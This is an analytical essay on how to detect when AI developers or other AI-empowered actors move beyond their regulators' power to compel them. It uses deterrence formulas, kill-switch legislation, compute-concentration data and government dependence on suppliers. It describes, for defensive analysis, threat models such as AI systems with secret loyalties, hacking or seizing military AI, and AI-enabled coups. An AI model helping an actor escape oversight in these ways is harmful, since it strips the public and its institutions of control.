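# Signs that the gap between AI-empowered actors and their overseers has become decisive

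## When the gap between AI-empowered actors and their overseers becomes decisive

An AI-empowered actor is a company, government body or small group whose power over others rests on control of advanced AI. The clearest examples are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A security agency or head of government with privileged access to those models would also qualify. Overseers are the regulators, inspectors, courts and legislatures legally responsible for checking such an actor. Overseers have rarely had as much money or expertise as the people they oversee, but oversight has often worked anyway. Bank examiners, for example, know less about a bank's books than the bank does. The concern with AI is that this disadvantage could grow until overseers can no longer make the actor do anything it does not already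 want to do.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power, adapting the sociologist Max Weber, as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. Power in this sense is a relation between two parties, so a developer's revenue, chips and model capabilities matter only to the extent that they change who prevails when the developer and its regulator want different things.

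### Why an obedient AI leaves its owner to be checked

Much AI safety research tries to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. If this research succeeded completely and every system did exactly what its owner asked, AIs would no longer act against their owners. But an owner could still act against everyone else, and would have a more reliable tool for doing so.

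Inchul Yum went further in 2024 and argued that progress on alignment probably makes the world less safe on balance, because aligned systems are easier for malicious people to control. Kirk-Giannini replies in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that many of the harms Yum lists, including surveillance, would occur with or without better alignment, and that Yum leaves out the catastrophe that alignment researchers are trying to prevent. This reply seems right about the net effect. But Kirk-Giannini agrees with Yum that malicious use is a second serious source of risk, which is enough to support the case for overseeing the owner.

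There is also reason to expect AI to weaken an old check on owners. Anyone who wanted to seize or abuse power has so far needed many helpers, and helpers can refuse. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, argues that a plainly illegitimate act fails when enough soldiers, officials and citizens refuse to go along with it, and that AI that can do their work makes their cooperation unnecessary. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Leaders of organizations that large have to persuade their workers that the work is at least acceptable, which they would not have to do with an AI workforce.

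Anthropic's remedy is to train Claude to refuse, as a conscientious soldier might, even when the request comes from Anthropic. This is a better design than pure obedience, but Anthropic imposes the check on itself, and no other developer has to copy it. Hadshar points out that people in authority might remove such safeguards once they became inconvenient, and that outsiders could find it very hard to detect an AI system with a secret loyalty to a few people.

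Overseers cannot leave the job to company boards either. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranks AI companies fourth among the actors he worries about, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and non-democratic countries with large data centres. Ordinary corporate governance exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, and he doubts it is adequate for companies with this much capability. He argues that AI companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would need to do to rule people would be illegal or at least very suspicious. This protects people only as long as somebody can act on the suspicion.

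A gap that overseers cannot close is far from certain. Hadshar lists several reasons why power might stay spread out: competition could keep strong models in many hands, the feedback loop of AI improving AI could turn out to be weak, and people who hold power today will fight to keep it if they can tell what is going on.

### A widening gap, a decisive gap and an irreversible one

A gap widens whenever the actor's power grows faster than the overseers' ability to check it, which is common and often harmless. Legislatures often delegate to central banks and expert agencies whose staff know far more than the legislators do. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, observes that such delegation works because the legislature can still monitor the agency, judge its performance and take the power back. Rost describes the capability gap in these cases as real but bounded.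 Evidence that a developer has pulled further ahead of its regulator does not by itself show that the gap has become decisive.

A gap is decisive when overseers could no longer compel the actor without causing more harm than they could bear, even if they were willing to act and worked together. The gap is not decisive if overseers could act but choose not to. One outmatched agency is little evidence of a decisive gap if a court, a legislature and a second ministry could still step in. A government's technical ability to switch off a company's systems does not count as power to compel it if doing so would also shut down the government's own hospitals and tax offices.

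A decisive gap is irreversible when overseers can no longer undo it. The point of no return is the moment after which they cannot regain the ability to compel the actor. A decisive gap may be reversible. For example, a government that cannot discipline its only AI supplier this year may be able to do so in two years, once it has found another supplier or a rival company has caught up. But an actor that nobody can compel has both the means and a motive to keep the gap from closing.

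Stead and Hobbs reserve the term "extreme" concentration for cases with three components: AI enables an actor to acquire power, the actor uses the power to disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes entrenched. A decisive gap can exist before the second or third occurs. Even if the actor behaves impeccably, its overseers can't compel it. Rost, drawing on the political theorist Philip Pettit, explains that this matters in itself because people are dominated if someone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, whether or not that person ever uses it.

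The term resembles "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014, in writing about superintelligence, as technological and other advantages large enough for their holder to achieve complete domination of the world. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* page adds that this depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The bar here is much lower, because the actor is compared with the bodies meant to check it rather than with all its rivals. Three equally strong developers could each be beyond their regulators' control without any of them having a decisive strategic advantage. Amodei makes a similar point about states: several powers might hold one another in balance while each represses its own population, which has no powerful AI to defend itself with. Conversely, a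 country might gain an advantage over every other country while its own courts still bind its leaders.

### Two conditions for oversight to work

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, supplied the standard way to think about deterrence. He assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Write *Y* for the income from the offence, *f* for the punishment in money terms, *p* for the probability of conviction and *U* for the person's utility function. The expected utility of offending is then

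*EU* = *p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*).

For an actor that cares only about average returns, *U* drops out and the expression reduces to *Y* − *p* × *f*. The offence pays if that amount is larger than the income from obeying the law. The gain from defiance, *g*, is *Y* minus that lawful income, so deterrence requires *p* × *f* > *g*.

Becker kept *p* as a single number. For AI oversight it is worth splitting, because a regulator may fail to notice a violation, or may notice it and get nowhere. Let *d* be the chance that overseers detect a violation, *e* the chance that they carry enforcement through once they have detected it, and *s* the sanction. The deterrence condition becomes

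*d* × *e* × *s* > *g*.

Suppose a developer stands to gain $1 billion by ignoring a rule, and the sanction (*s*) is $3 billion. Overseers have a 50% chance of detecting the violation (*d* = 0.5) and complete enforcement in 40% of the cases they detect (*e* = 0.4). The expected sanction is 0.5 × 0.4 × $3 billion, or $0.6 billion, which is less than the developer would gain. To make the expected sanction exceed the gain by changing only one term, overseers would have to raise *d* above 0.83, *e* above 0.67, or *s* above $5 billion.

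Experience gives some reason not to rely on raising *s*, although it is always the easiest fix on paper, since a legislature can increase a fine more easily than it can hire investigators. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that changes in the probability of punishment affect offending more than changes in its severity, though he adds that no prominent theory of the time explained why. AI-empowered actors pose a further difficulty because, if defiance lets them escape enforcement later, *e* falls towards zero and no legal sanction can make up for that.

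The formula also assumes that *d* and *e* can fall separately, which Rost gives a reason to doubt. He argues that checks that work independently when the difference in capability is modest start to fail together when it is radical, because they all depend on the same capacity for oversight. He is writing about a hypothetical superintelligent AI with authority over people, but the same mechanism applies to people who use AI. A regulator that loses half its technical staff may find fewer violations and also lose more of the cases it brings. If both *d* and *e* halve in the example above, the expected sanction falls to a quarter of its value, $0.15 billion.

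Deterrence also has to make sense for the party doing the deterring. Let *c* be the cost to the overseer of imposing the sanction and *v* what the actor's compliance is worth to the overseer. The cost condition is

*c* < *v*.

Suppose compliance in the example is worth $2 billion to the public, and the only effective sanction is to suspend a service that government departments rely on, which would cause $2.5 billion in disruption. A sensible overseer will not impose the sanction. The developer can work this out too, so it estimates *e* as close to zero however strict the law is, and the deterrence condition then fails.

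The gap is decisive when no measure still within overseers' reach satisfies both conditions. Failure to meet the conditions at today's values is a weaker finding, because overseers may still be able to train evaluators, rewrite the penalties or find a second supplier.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, gives some real values for *s*. It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to shut their models down, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. The developer would have to confirm that it had obeyed, and the department would have to verify this by audit, telemetry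 or on-site inspection, so the weak point is the ratio of *s* to *g* rather than detection. The bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day, so a fine of $20 million a day would far exceed what the smallest of them earn from it. But the same fine comes to $7.3 billion over a year, and a developer that expected to lose more than that by switching its model off would do better to pay, even if enforcement were certain. The newsletter writer Zvi made the same objection in *AI #179 Part 2* when the bill appeared, saying that the fine is highly affordable if the alternative is not serving the model at all.

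The bill's sponsors paid more attention to *c*. Lieu complains that the government has no options between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". The bill would require the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as graduated measures such as slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. These milder measures harm the overseer less, so it can credibly threaten to use them.

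### Physical force as the last resort

Fines and licences work partly because the state can take stronger action if a developer ignores them. If a developer ignored a shutdown order and paid the daily penalty, the Secretary could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court for its own order. If the developer ignored the court too, officers could enter the data centre and cut the power.

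The possibility of force reduces the expected gain from defiance even if nobody uses it, because it limits how long that gain can last. A developer that makes $30 million a day by defying an order makes $150 million if officers close the site after five days, and nearly $11 billion if nobody can close it for a year. A government that has run out of fines can still use force against an actor with no soldiers and a known address, which is the practical meaning of Amodei's remark that AI companies lack the infrastructure of a state.

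Force would fail in several circumstances. If the developer has copies of the model running in other countries, seizing a building would leave the system running. If public services run in the same data centre, seizing it would disrupt them, so the cost condition applies to seizure as well as to fines. The actor might also be able to resist. Amodei describes swarms of autonomous drones that could defeat any military, and thinks that only a defender with comparably powerful AI could counter them. He also fears a runaway lead, in which each generation of AI helps to build the next and nobody catches up. Hadshar adds that an actor with a strong enough advantage in hacking could disable or take over the military AI systems that a government planned to send against it. If the actor is the government itself, it may already command the people and machines needed to seize the system, which makes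 AI-enabled coups a separate problem.

A less dramatic failure may be more likely than any of these, in which no occasion for using force arises. Amodei suggests that a takeover through surveillance and propaganda might never present a clear moment when people could see what was happening and agree that a drastic response was justified.

### What each sign measures

A warning sign is something observable that is more likely if the gap is becoming decisive than if it is not. The two conditions imply that such signs should track *d* and *g*. Overseers cannot observe either directly, but they can observe things correlated with them.

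| Candidate sign | Term it measures | Change for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators' ability to evaluate AI systems | *d* | Evaluators lack the access or skill to find violations |
| Enforcement record | *e* | Cases collapse, or agencies never bring them |
| Government dependence on a few developers | *c* | Replacing a supplier takes longer than the government could manage without one |
| Concentration of computing power | *g* and bargaining power | Fewer companies hold what everyone else needs |
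| Lead in unreleased systems | *g* and bargaining power | Developers keep stronger models to themselves for longer |
| Weakened checks inside government | *e* and the last resort of force | Officials who could refuse or investigate lose their posts or powers |

Bargaining power has no variable of its own, but it affects both *g* and *c*. An actor with a scarce resource has more to gain from keeping control of it, which raises *g*. The actor can also offer the overseer access or threaten to withhold it, which raises *c*. Concentration and unreleased systems therefore put pressure on both conditions. An unreleased system may also lower *d*, because evaluators can hardly test a model they do not know about.

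Some of these signs change before the gap becomes decisive (leading signs), and others change only afterwards (lagging signs). Dependence is usually a leading sign, because a government signs the contracts and lets its own systems lapse years before any dispute shows how little choice it has left. A defied court order is almost purely a lagging sign, so although it would be the most convincing evidence available, it might come too late to be useful. Most enforcement failures fall somewhere in between, because an agency that loses a small case learns something about how it would fare in a large one.

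### Five tests for a warning sign

A number that is easy to collect and sounds alarming may still be worthless as a warning. Five tests help to sort the candidates.

1. Does the sign give enough lead time? Lead time runs from the appearance of the sign to the point of no return. It has to exceed reaction time, which is how long overseers need to notice the sign, decide on a measure and put it into force. The AI Kill Switch Act gives an idea of how long that can be. The draft bears the date 13 July 2026. On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, was still quoting a campaigner who hoped that the next Congress would advance it. Had the president signed it that very day, the department would have had another 90 days to write the central rule, which makes seven months from draft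 to rule in a case with sponsors from both parties. A sign that appears three months before the point of no return would be no help to a legislature that moves at this speed.

2. Can outsiders see it? Hadshar notes that powerful people in companies and governments have reasons to obscure what they are doing, and that even willing developers may find it hard to share details of a system's capabilities without leaking sensitive information. A sign that only the actor can observe gives the overseer whatever the actor chooses to report.

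3. Is it rare when oversight is sound? Regulators lose cases and complain of small budgets in healthy systems too. Suppose that a sign appears in 80% of situations where the gap is becoming decisive and in 40% of situations where it is not. For someone who began with a 10% suspicion, seeing the sign raises it to only about 18%. If the sign appeared in just 5% of sound situations, the same observation would raise the suspicion to 64%.

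4. Is it hard to manipulate? Once overseers announce that they are watching a number, the actor has a reason to manage it. A developer can choose which safety tests to publish. It has much less control over a court docket or the date on which a government contract expires. Manipulation can also run in the other direction, since a company's rivals, or an agency in search of a larger budget, may want a sign to look worse than it is.

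5. Does it tell lost capacity from lack of will? Overseers who could act and decline to do so have a political problem, and persuasion or an election can solve it. In September 2026 the Senate blocked a separate measure, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. As The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) records, Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objecting senator can stop. The episode is evidence about what senators wanted. It has almost no bearing on whether the government could have shut a model down. Better evidence on that point came in June, when, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), export controls issued by the Commerce Department temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models. One department using powers it already had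 could restrict a leading developer, which makes it hard to argue that the gap between the US government and Anthropic was decisive that month. How the government would have fared against a company determined to resist is a different matter.

The fifth test is the hardest to apply, because the cost condition can make lost capacity look like reluctance. A minister who declines to suspend an AI supplier may disagree with the policy, or may have learned that the ministry would stop working within a week. An outsider can't tell which without knowing the minister's reasons or having an independent estimate of the disruption. An actor can also make its overseers unwilling to act. Hadshar describes AI-powered lobbying tailored to each member of Congress, with offers of campaign money and AI help for re-election, though she stresses that nobody yet knows how well it would work. Legislators won over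 in this way would keep all their legal powers, so by the strict definition the gap would not be decisive. But if the actor could keep them won over indefinitely, the distinction would matter little to anyone else. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they came to want to. The same question about a single actor is the most useful one to ask when a sign might reflect a lack of will.

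## Concentration of frontier computing power

Compute, the computing capacity used to develop and run AI, is the easiest part of an AI-empowered actor's strength for outsiders to measure, because it fills large buildings and the biggest sites draw as much electricity as a medium-sized city. If a handful of firms hold most of it, anyone else who wants advanced AI, including governments, has to deal with them. People who think regulators are losing control therefore often cite figures on concentration.

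Who owns AI chips, who uses them, and how much public bodies own are separate measures of concentration, and confusing them can make the situation look much better or worse than it is. At the end of 2025, five companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute. The five developers with the most compute, a different group, probably used less than half of the world total. Public bodies owned about 15% of the AI supercomputer capacity that researchers could trace earlier that year.

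### Who owns the chips, who uses them and what the public holds

Most of the available numbers come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. To convert another chip, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by the H100's. A million Google TPUv7 chips, each rated at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Performance on real workloads rarely matches the specifications, so the unit is only a rough guide to useful work.

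Epoch AI estimates that the five big owners, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, increased their combined share of AI computing power from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. Google alone held about 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together held just over 5%. Epoch infers most of these figures from indirect evidence. Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers bring in roughly half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company spends on buildings and equipment.

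Owning chips and using them are very different things here. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they run on and rent them from cloud companies. Google DeepMind, meanwhile, probably gets less than half of its parent company's chips, because Google rents many of them out and needs others for products such as advertising. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

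| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts of capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's fleet, times an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's fleet, times an estimated share |
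| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | The size of its data centres |

The quality of this evidence varies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts OpenAI's power figure into chips and gets almost the same number from the company's reported cloud spending (1.64 million). For DeepMind, Epoch starts with the 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assumes that 69% were running, and assigns DeepMind 46% of those. The 46% is partly guesswork and could be anything from 32% to 67%. Anthropic's figure rests on a competitor's estimate that puts its power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Late growth or cheaper chips could explain the mismatch.

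Converting these figures into shares of the world total also requires knowing how many chips were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably in operation, depending on how long installation takes. The five medians in the table add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million. The claim that the five used under half therefore depends on chips having been installed fairly quickly.

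*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) used public information on about 500 systems and found that the private share of their total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%, with the rest in mixed ownership. The performance of the leading public systems still grew 1.9-fold a year, but that of the leading private ones grew 2.7-fold. By March 2025 the largest public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. The dataset covers only 10–20% of existing capacity, and since governments publish more about their machines than companies do, the true public share may be lower still. However, public bodies can rent private machines, so owning a small share does not mean that governments have nothing to run AI on.

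All these figures are at least a year old and have probably changed in 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100 chips. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had built it for its own use. In May, Epoch AI calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they would hold 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. Epoch calls this extrapolation naive, partly because chip factories may be unable to keep up.

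### What a concentration index adds

Competition authorities often summarize market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares. It ranges from close to zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000, for a monopoly. Under US merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

If the five developers in the table are the whole market, OpenAI's share is 28.45%, DeepMind's 25.84%, Anthropic's 19.42%, Meta's 16.26% and SpaceXAI's 10.04%, which gives

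HHI = 28.45² + 25.84² + 19.42² + 16.26² + 10.04² ≈ 2,220.

This is well over the threshold, and the index remains over it for any values within Epoch's five 90% ranges. The values that make the shares as equal as possible lower the index to about 2,060. The most unequal combination, with DeepMind at the top of its range and the other four at the bottom, raises it to about 2,810. Both extremes require several estimates to be badly wrong at once, so the true figure is probably much closer to the middle.

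However, five firms with identical shares would score 2,000. Any market of five firms is therefore "highly concentrated", however evenly they divide it, and an analyst who decides to count five developers has already settled the answer. The choice of market matters far more than the errors in Epoch's data:

| Market | Approximate HHI |
|---|---|
| Five US developers, at Epoch's medians | 2,220 |
| The same five, across Epoch's ranges | 2,060–2,810 |
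| The five plus Chinese companies | 1,640–1,840 |
| Owners of all AI chips sold | 1,150–1,600 |
| Users of all AI chips in operation | 330–710 |

The third row matters because Epoch's user estimates so far cover only American developers. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the chips sold, or roughly 1 million H100-equivalents. Adding these to the market brings the index down to about 1,840 if a single developer used them all, and to 1,640 if many small ones did. The second case is probably nearer the truth, which would put the market below the line. (These totals leave out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.)

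Google's 25% share adds 625 points to the total for owners, and Meta's share of roughly 10% adds another 100. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together hold another 36%. If no owner outside these five has more than about 5%, no plausible split of the remaining shares brings the total to 1,800. The last row assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents are in operation. Its lower figure assumes that everyone outside the five developers has a tiny share, and its upper figure allows other users up to 1 million H100-equivalents each.

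The figures in the first and last rows are both arithmetically correct, but the first can be cited to show that AI is dangerously concentrated and the last to show the opposite. The narrow market is better for questions about frontier models, since a chip that recommends videos on Instagram is no immediate help to a ministry that needs a frontier model. The wide market is better for asking whether a new developer could get started, because most of those chips could in principle change hands, though this may be slow and expensive because much of the supply is already under long contracts.

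The index is more useful for following one market over time. For example, moving the 300,000 H100-equivalents of Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 figures raises the five-firm index from 2,220 to about 2,360. An overseer who saw several changes of that size in the same direction would learn that concentration was rising or falling, whether the index was above or below 1,800.

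### Bargaining power or a short list of sites

If the index really is high and rising, that seems bad for overseers, because control of a scarce resource raises both *g* and *c*. For example, a government that punishes one of five suppliers has only four others to turn to.

A regulator can watch five companies more easily than five thousand. Frontier computing is also physically conspicuous. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus, as of March 2025, held 200,000 chips, had hardware costing $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 homes. At the end of 2025, the two Colossus facilities in Memphis contained about 550,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, nine-tenths of the computing power SpaceXAI used. An Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000, or some 40% of Anthropic's total. Inspectors could have visited both places in a week. If chips spread to many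 small sites that nobody tracked, overseers would lose this advantage.

When developers rent computing power, overseers can also act against the firms that supply it. A court that could not get OpenAI to comply might order Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave to stop serving it. This works best when a developer has few suppliers, but in 2026 both leading developers were adding more. OpenAI signed with Amazon in February, and Anthropic took on CoreWeave and SpaceX. Sharing sites also makes a shutdown more disruptive. Closing Colossus 1 would once have hurt only its owner, but since Anthropic's deal to use the site, it would also hurt Anthropic's customers.

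The effect of this concentration on oversight depends on where the overseer is located. The United States hosts about 75% of the computing capacity in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, and China hosts 15%. The American systems have 17 times the total computing power of those in the European Union. An EU regulator therefore faces the same powerful suppliers as its American counterpart but has few frontier sites it can enter on its own territory. It would have to rely on fines or on barring a developer from its market.

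Whether the gap has become decisive for a particular government depends on whether it can monitor the big computing sites and halt them without consequences it could not accept. Monitoring was mostly a proposal in late 2026. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log every workload in a database, with its chip-hours and purpose, and to publish the totals. They think a company under pressure could cheat a basic version of this scheme, but that stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to catch a large change, such as the one in their example, where a company uses 66% of its compute to improve capabilities when it is racing and 20% when it has agreed to slow down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a voluntary version, which a developer could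 leave when overseers most need it. The company would report how it divides its compute and give outside evaluators access to internal data.

There is less evidence about whether a government could halt a training run. The AI Kill Switch Act was still a bill in November 2026. The export controls that blocked access to new Anthropic models in June showed that a government department could restrict a product, but not that it could stop a training run inside a data centre. Future sites may also be beyond the reach of American officers. Epoch AI's data on public and private capacity include a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw 5 gigawatts, more than twice OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

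This suggests that in 2026 the concentration of computing power was still more of an unused advantage for the US government than a sign of its defeat. The government had a short list of large sites on its own soil but had not yet built the means to inspect or stop them. Most other governments had no such list and also had to deal with the suppliers' bargaining power.

### Why chips are a loose guide to capability

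Compute, the measure used so far in this section, is a poor guide to what an actor can do, even among the leaders. DeepMind probably had the second-largest supply of compute at the end of 2025, yet Epoch AI judged in May that it was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at agentic coding (programming tasks that a model carries out largely by itself). DeepSeek was not far behind the leaders in quality, although Chinese companies together owned a twentieth of the chips.

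On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), quotes his warning that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ could miss highly capable models. Anthropic had accepted that threshold as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, an AI safety law, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models than rivals' models, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals do.

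McCandlish also said, according to IT之家, that much of the recent growth in capabilities came from better algorithms and not only from more compute. An outside estimate is consistent with this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year, a fall that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as software progress. As Epoch AI describes the method, it combines the trend in frontier models' capabilities with data on their training compute to estimate statistically how much of the improvement software and compute each explain. A sixfold gain is 2.6 doublings a year, compared with 2.1 for the compute in the largest training runs, which grew about 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. On these numbers, software contributes somewhat more than half of the combined gain.

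The sixfold rate means that any rule based on a fixed number of operations will become outdated. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and about 10²⁵ after 15 months. Lowering the threshold tenfold, as Anthropic recommends, would therefore give regulators a little over a year before models as strong as those covered today start to fall below it.

Compute still matters. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations 4 times as efficient. If real improvements behave like this, a small rival that copies a leader's methods gets only part of the benefit, and better algorithms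 can widen the lead of whoever has the most chips. Developers also keep many of their methods secret, a form of concentration that chip counts don't measure.

The same disclosure set off an argument about whether governments could still verify an international slowdown by watching data centres. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called it really bad news for such plans, because developers might soon be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, rightly replied that this depends on which capabilities are dangerous. Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guesses, from outside the company, that matching one of those would still take about 10²⁶ even with the newest methods. A large share of the world's chips also has uses that efficient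 training does not replace, such as running more experiments or more copies of a model at once.

An overseer who wants a closer indicator of capability could ask for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers set their own limits based partly on this measure, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both now published their loss curves. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but warns of drawbacks. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Outsiders also cannot measure loss themselves, whereas they can roughly count chips.

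### How concentration does on the five tests

Concentration gives overseers a long lead time, at least if the point of no return comes through control of hardware. Companies plan large campuses years ahead, and even in Epoch's naive projection two developers need about five years to absorb most of the world's compute. But the statistics come out much later than the construction plans. Epoch published its user estimates for December 2025 in September 2026, and a developer that quadruples its compute every year would have nearly tripled it in those nine months. For early warning, overseers should watch contracts and building sites and use the published shares to check what they find.

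Outsiders can tell fairly well who owns the chips, since ownership leaves traces in company accounts and power demand. They know much less about how Google and Meta divide their chips internally; the estimate for DeepMind, for example, ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

The main weakness of this sign is that it is common even when the gap is not becoming decisive. Regulators can still compel firms in many industries dominated by a few large companies, and the five owners already held 63% of AI compute in early 2024. For example, if high concentration appears in 90% of cases where the gap is becoming decisive and 70% of cases where it is not, observing it should raise the estimated probability of such a gap from 10% to only 12.5%. A sudden jump in one firm's share would be stronger evidence because it is less common.

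This sign is harder to manipulate than most because nobody can hide a 300-megawatt site for long. A developer could still make its share look smaller by having a cloud company run its models as part of the cloud company's own business. Epoch leaves out the chips that Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models in 2025, which may have equalled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Rivals also have reasons to slant the numbers, and the main evidence for Anthropic's capacity came from OpenAI.

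Finally, the concentration of computing power does not show whether a government has lost the ability to control the companies that hold it or lacks the will to. A government that lets five companies hold most of the world's chips may be content with the arrangement or afraid to disturb it. It could learn more from a trial in which inspectors ordered one large data centre to pause a training run, timed the response and checked for themselves that the chips had stopped. The government would then know whether it could halt that site and roughly how much doing so would cost.

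## Government dependence on a few AI developers

A government that depends on a developer's models may hesitate to punish that developer. This dependence raises *c* in the cost condition, *c* < *v*, where *c* is what the overseer loses by imposing a sanction.

The best evidence so far comes from a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. At the start of the year, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model the department had authorised for classified work. By 10 September, a senior official said, about 90% of that work had moved to other companies' models. So the department could do without one developer, given six and a half months, but it is still unknown whether it could do without all of them.

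### What a government would lose

A government's dependence on a supplier is what it would lose by cutting that supplier off. Some of the loss lasts only until a replacement is working, and some may be permanent because the replacement is worse. Let *m* be the monthly loss while a function has no adequate model, *T* the switching time (how long the government needs to replace one supplier with another) and *q* the permanent loss. Then

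*c* = *m* × *T* + *q*.

Suppose a department loses $200 million for each month it goes without its AI supplier, and a rival's model would be just as good, so *q* is zero. Cutting the supplier off costs $1.2 billion if switching takes six months and $3.6 billion if it takes 18. If the supplier's compliance is worth $2 billion, as in the earlier example, the department can credibly threaten to cut the supplier off only if switching takes less than ten months.

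A phase-out reduces *m* because the old model keeps working while staff install the new one. But this requires that the supplier cooperate, or at least that it cannot stop the department from using the old model.

A government can depend on frontier AI developers as a group without depending on any one of them. If it uses five, the loss of one may do little harm as long as the other four can take over its work. But losing all five at once could be ruinous, because the government would have to build its own model or go back to older methods. Such a government could discipline any single developer but not the whole industry, which matters when developers want the same thing, such as weaker regulation, or when employees at all of them object to the same use of their models.

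### What to measure

Few governments could put a dollar figure on *m*. They can still collect five facts about each critical function, such as paying benefits or identifying military targets:

- How many suppliers are interchangeable? A company counts only if its model already has security approval for the function and staff have tried it there. A signed contract is not enough.
- How long would a switch take? The estimate should include approvals, rebuilding the connections to other software and retraining staff.
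- Who owns the data and the platform? A model usually sits inside other software, which stores the data and presents the results. A government that does not own this software may be able to change models and still be unable to leave.
- What does the contract allow? The terms that matter are the supplier's limits on use, its right to withdraw, and whether the government keeps a working copy of the model if it does.
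- How much of the work could continue with no frontier model at all? This is the only one of the five that directly measures dependence on the whole group.

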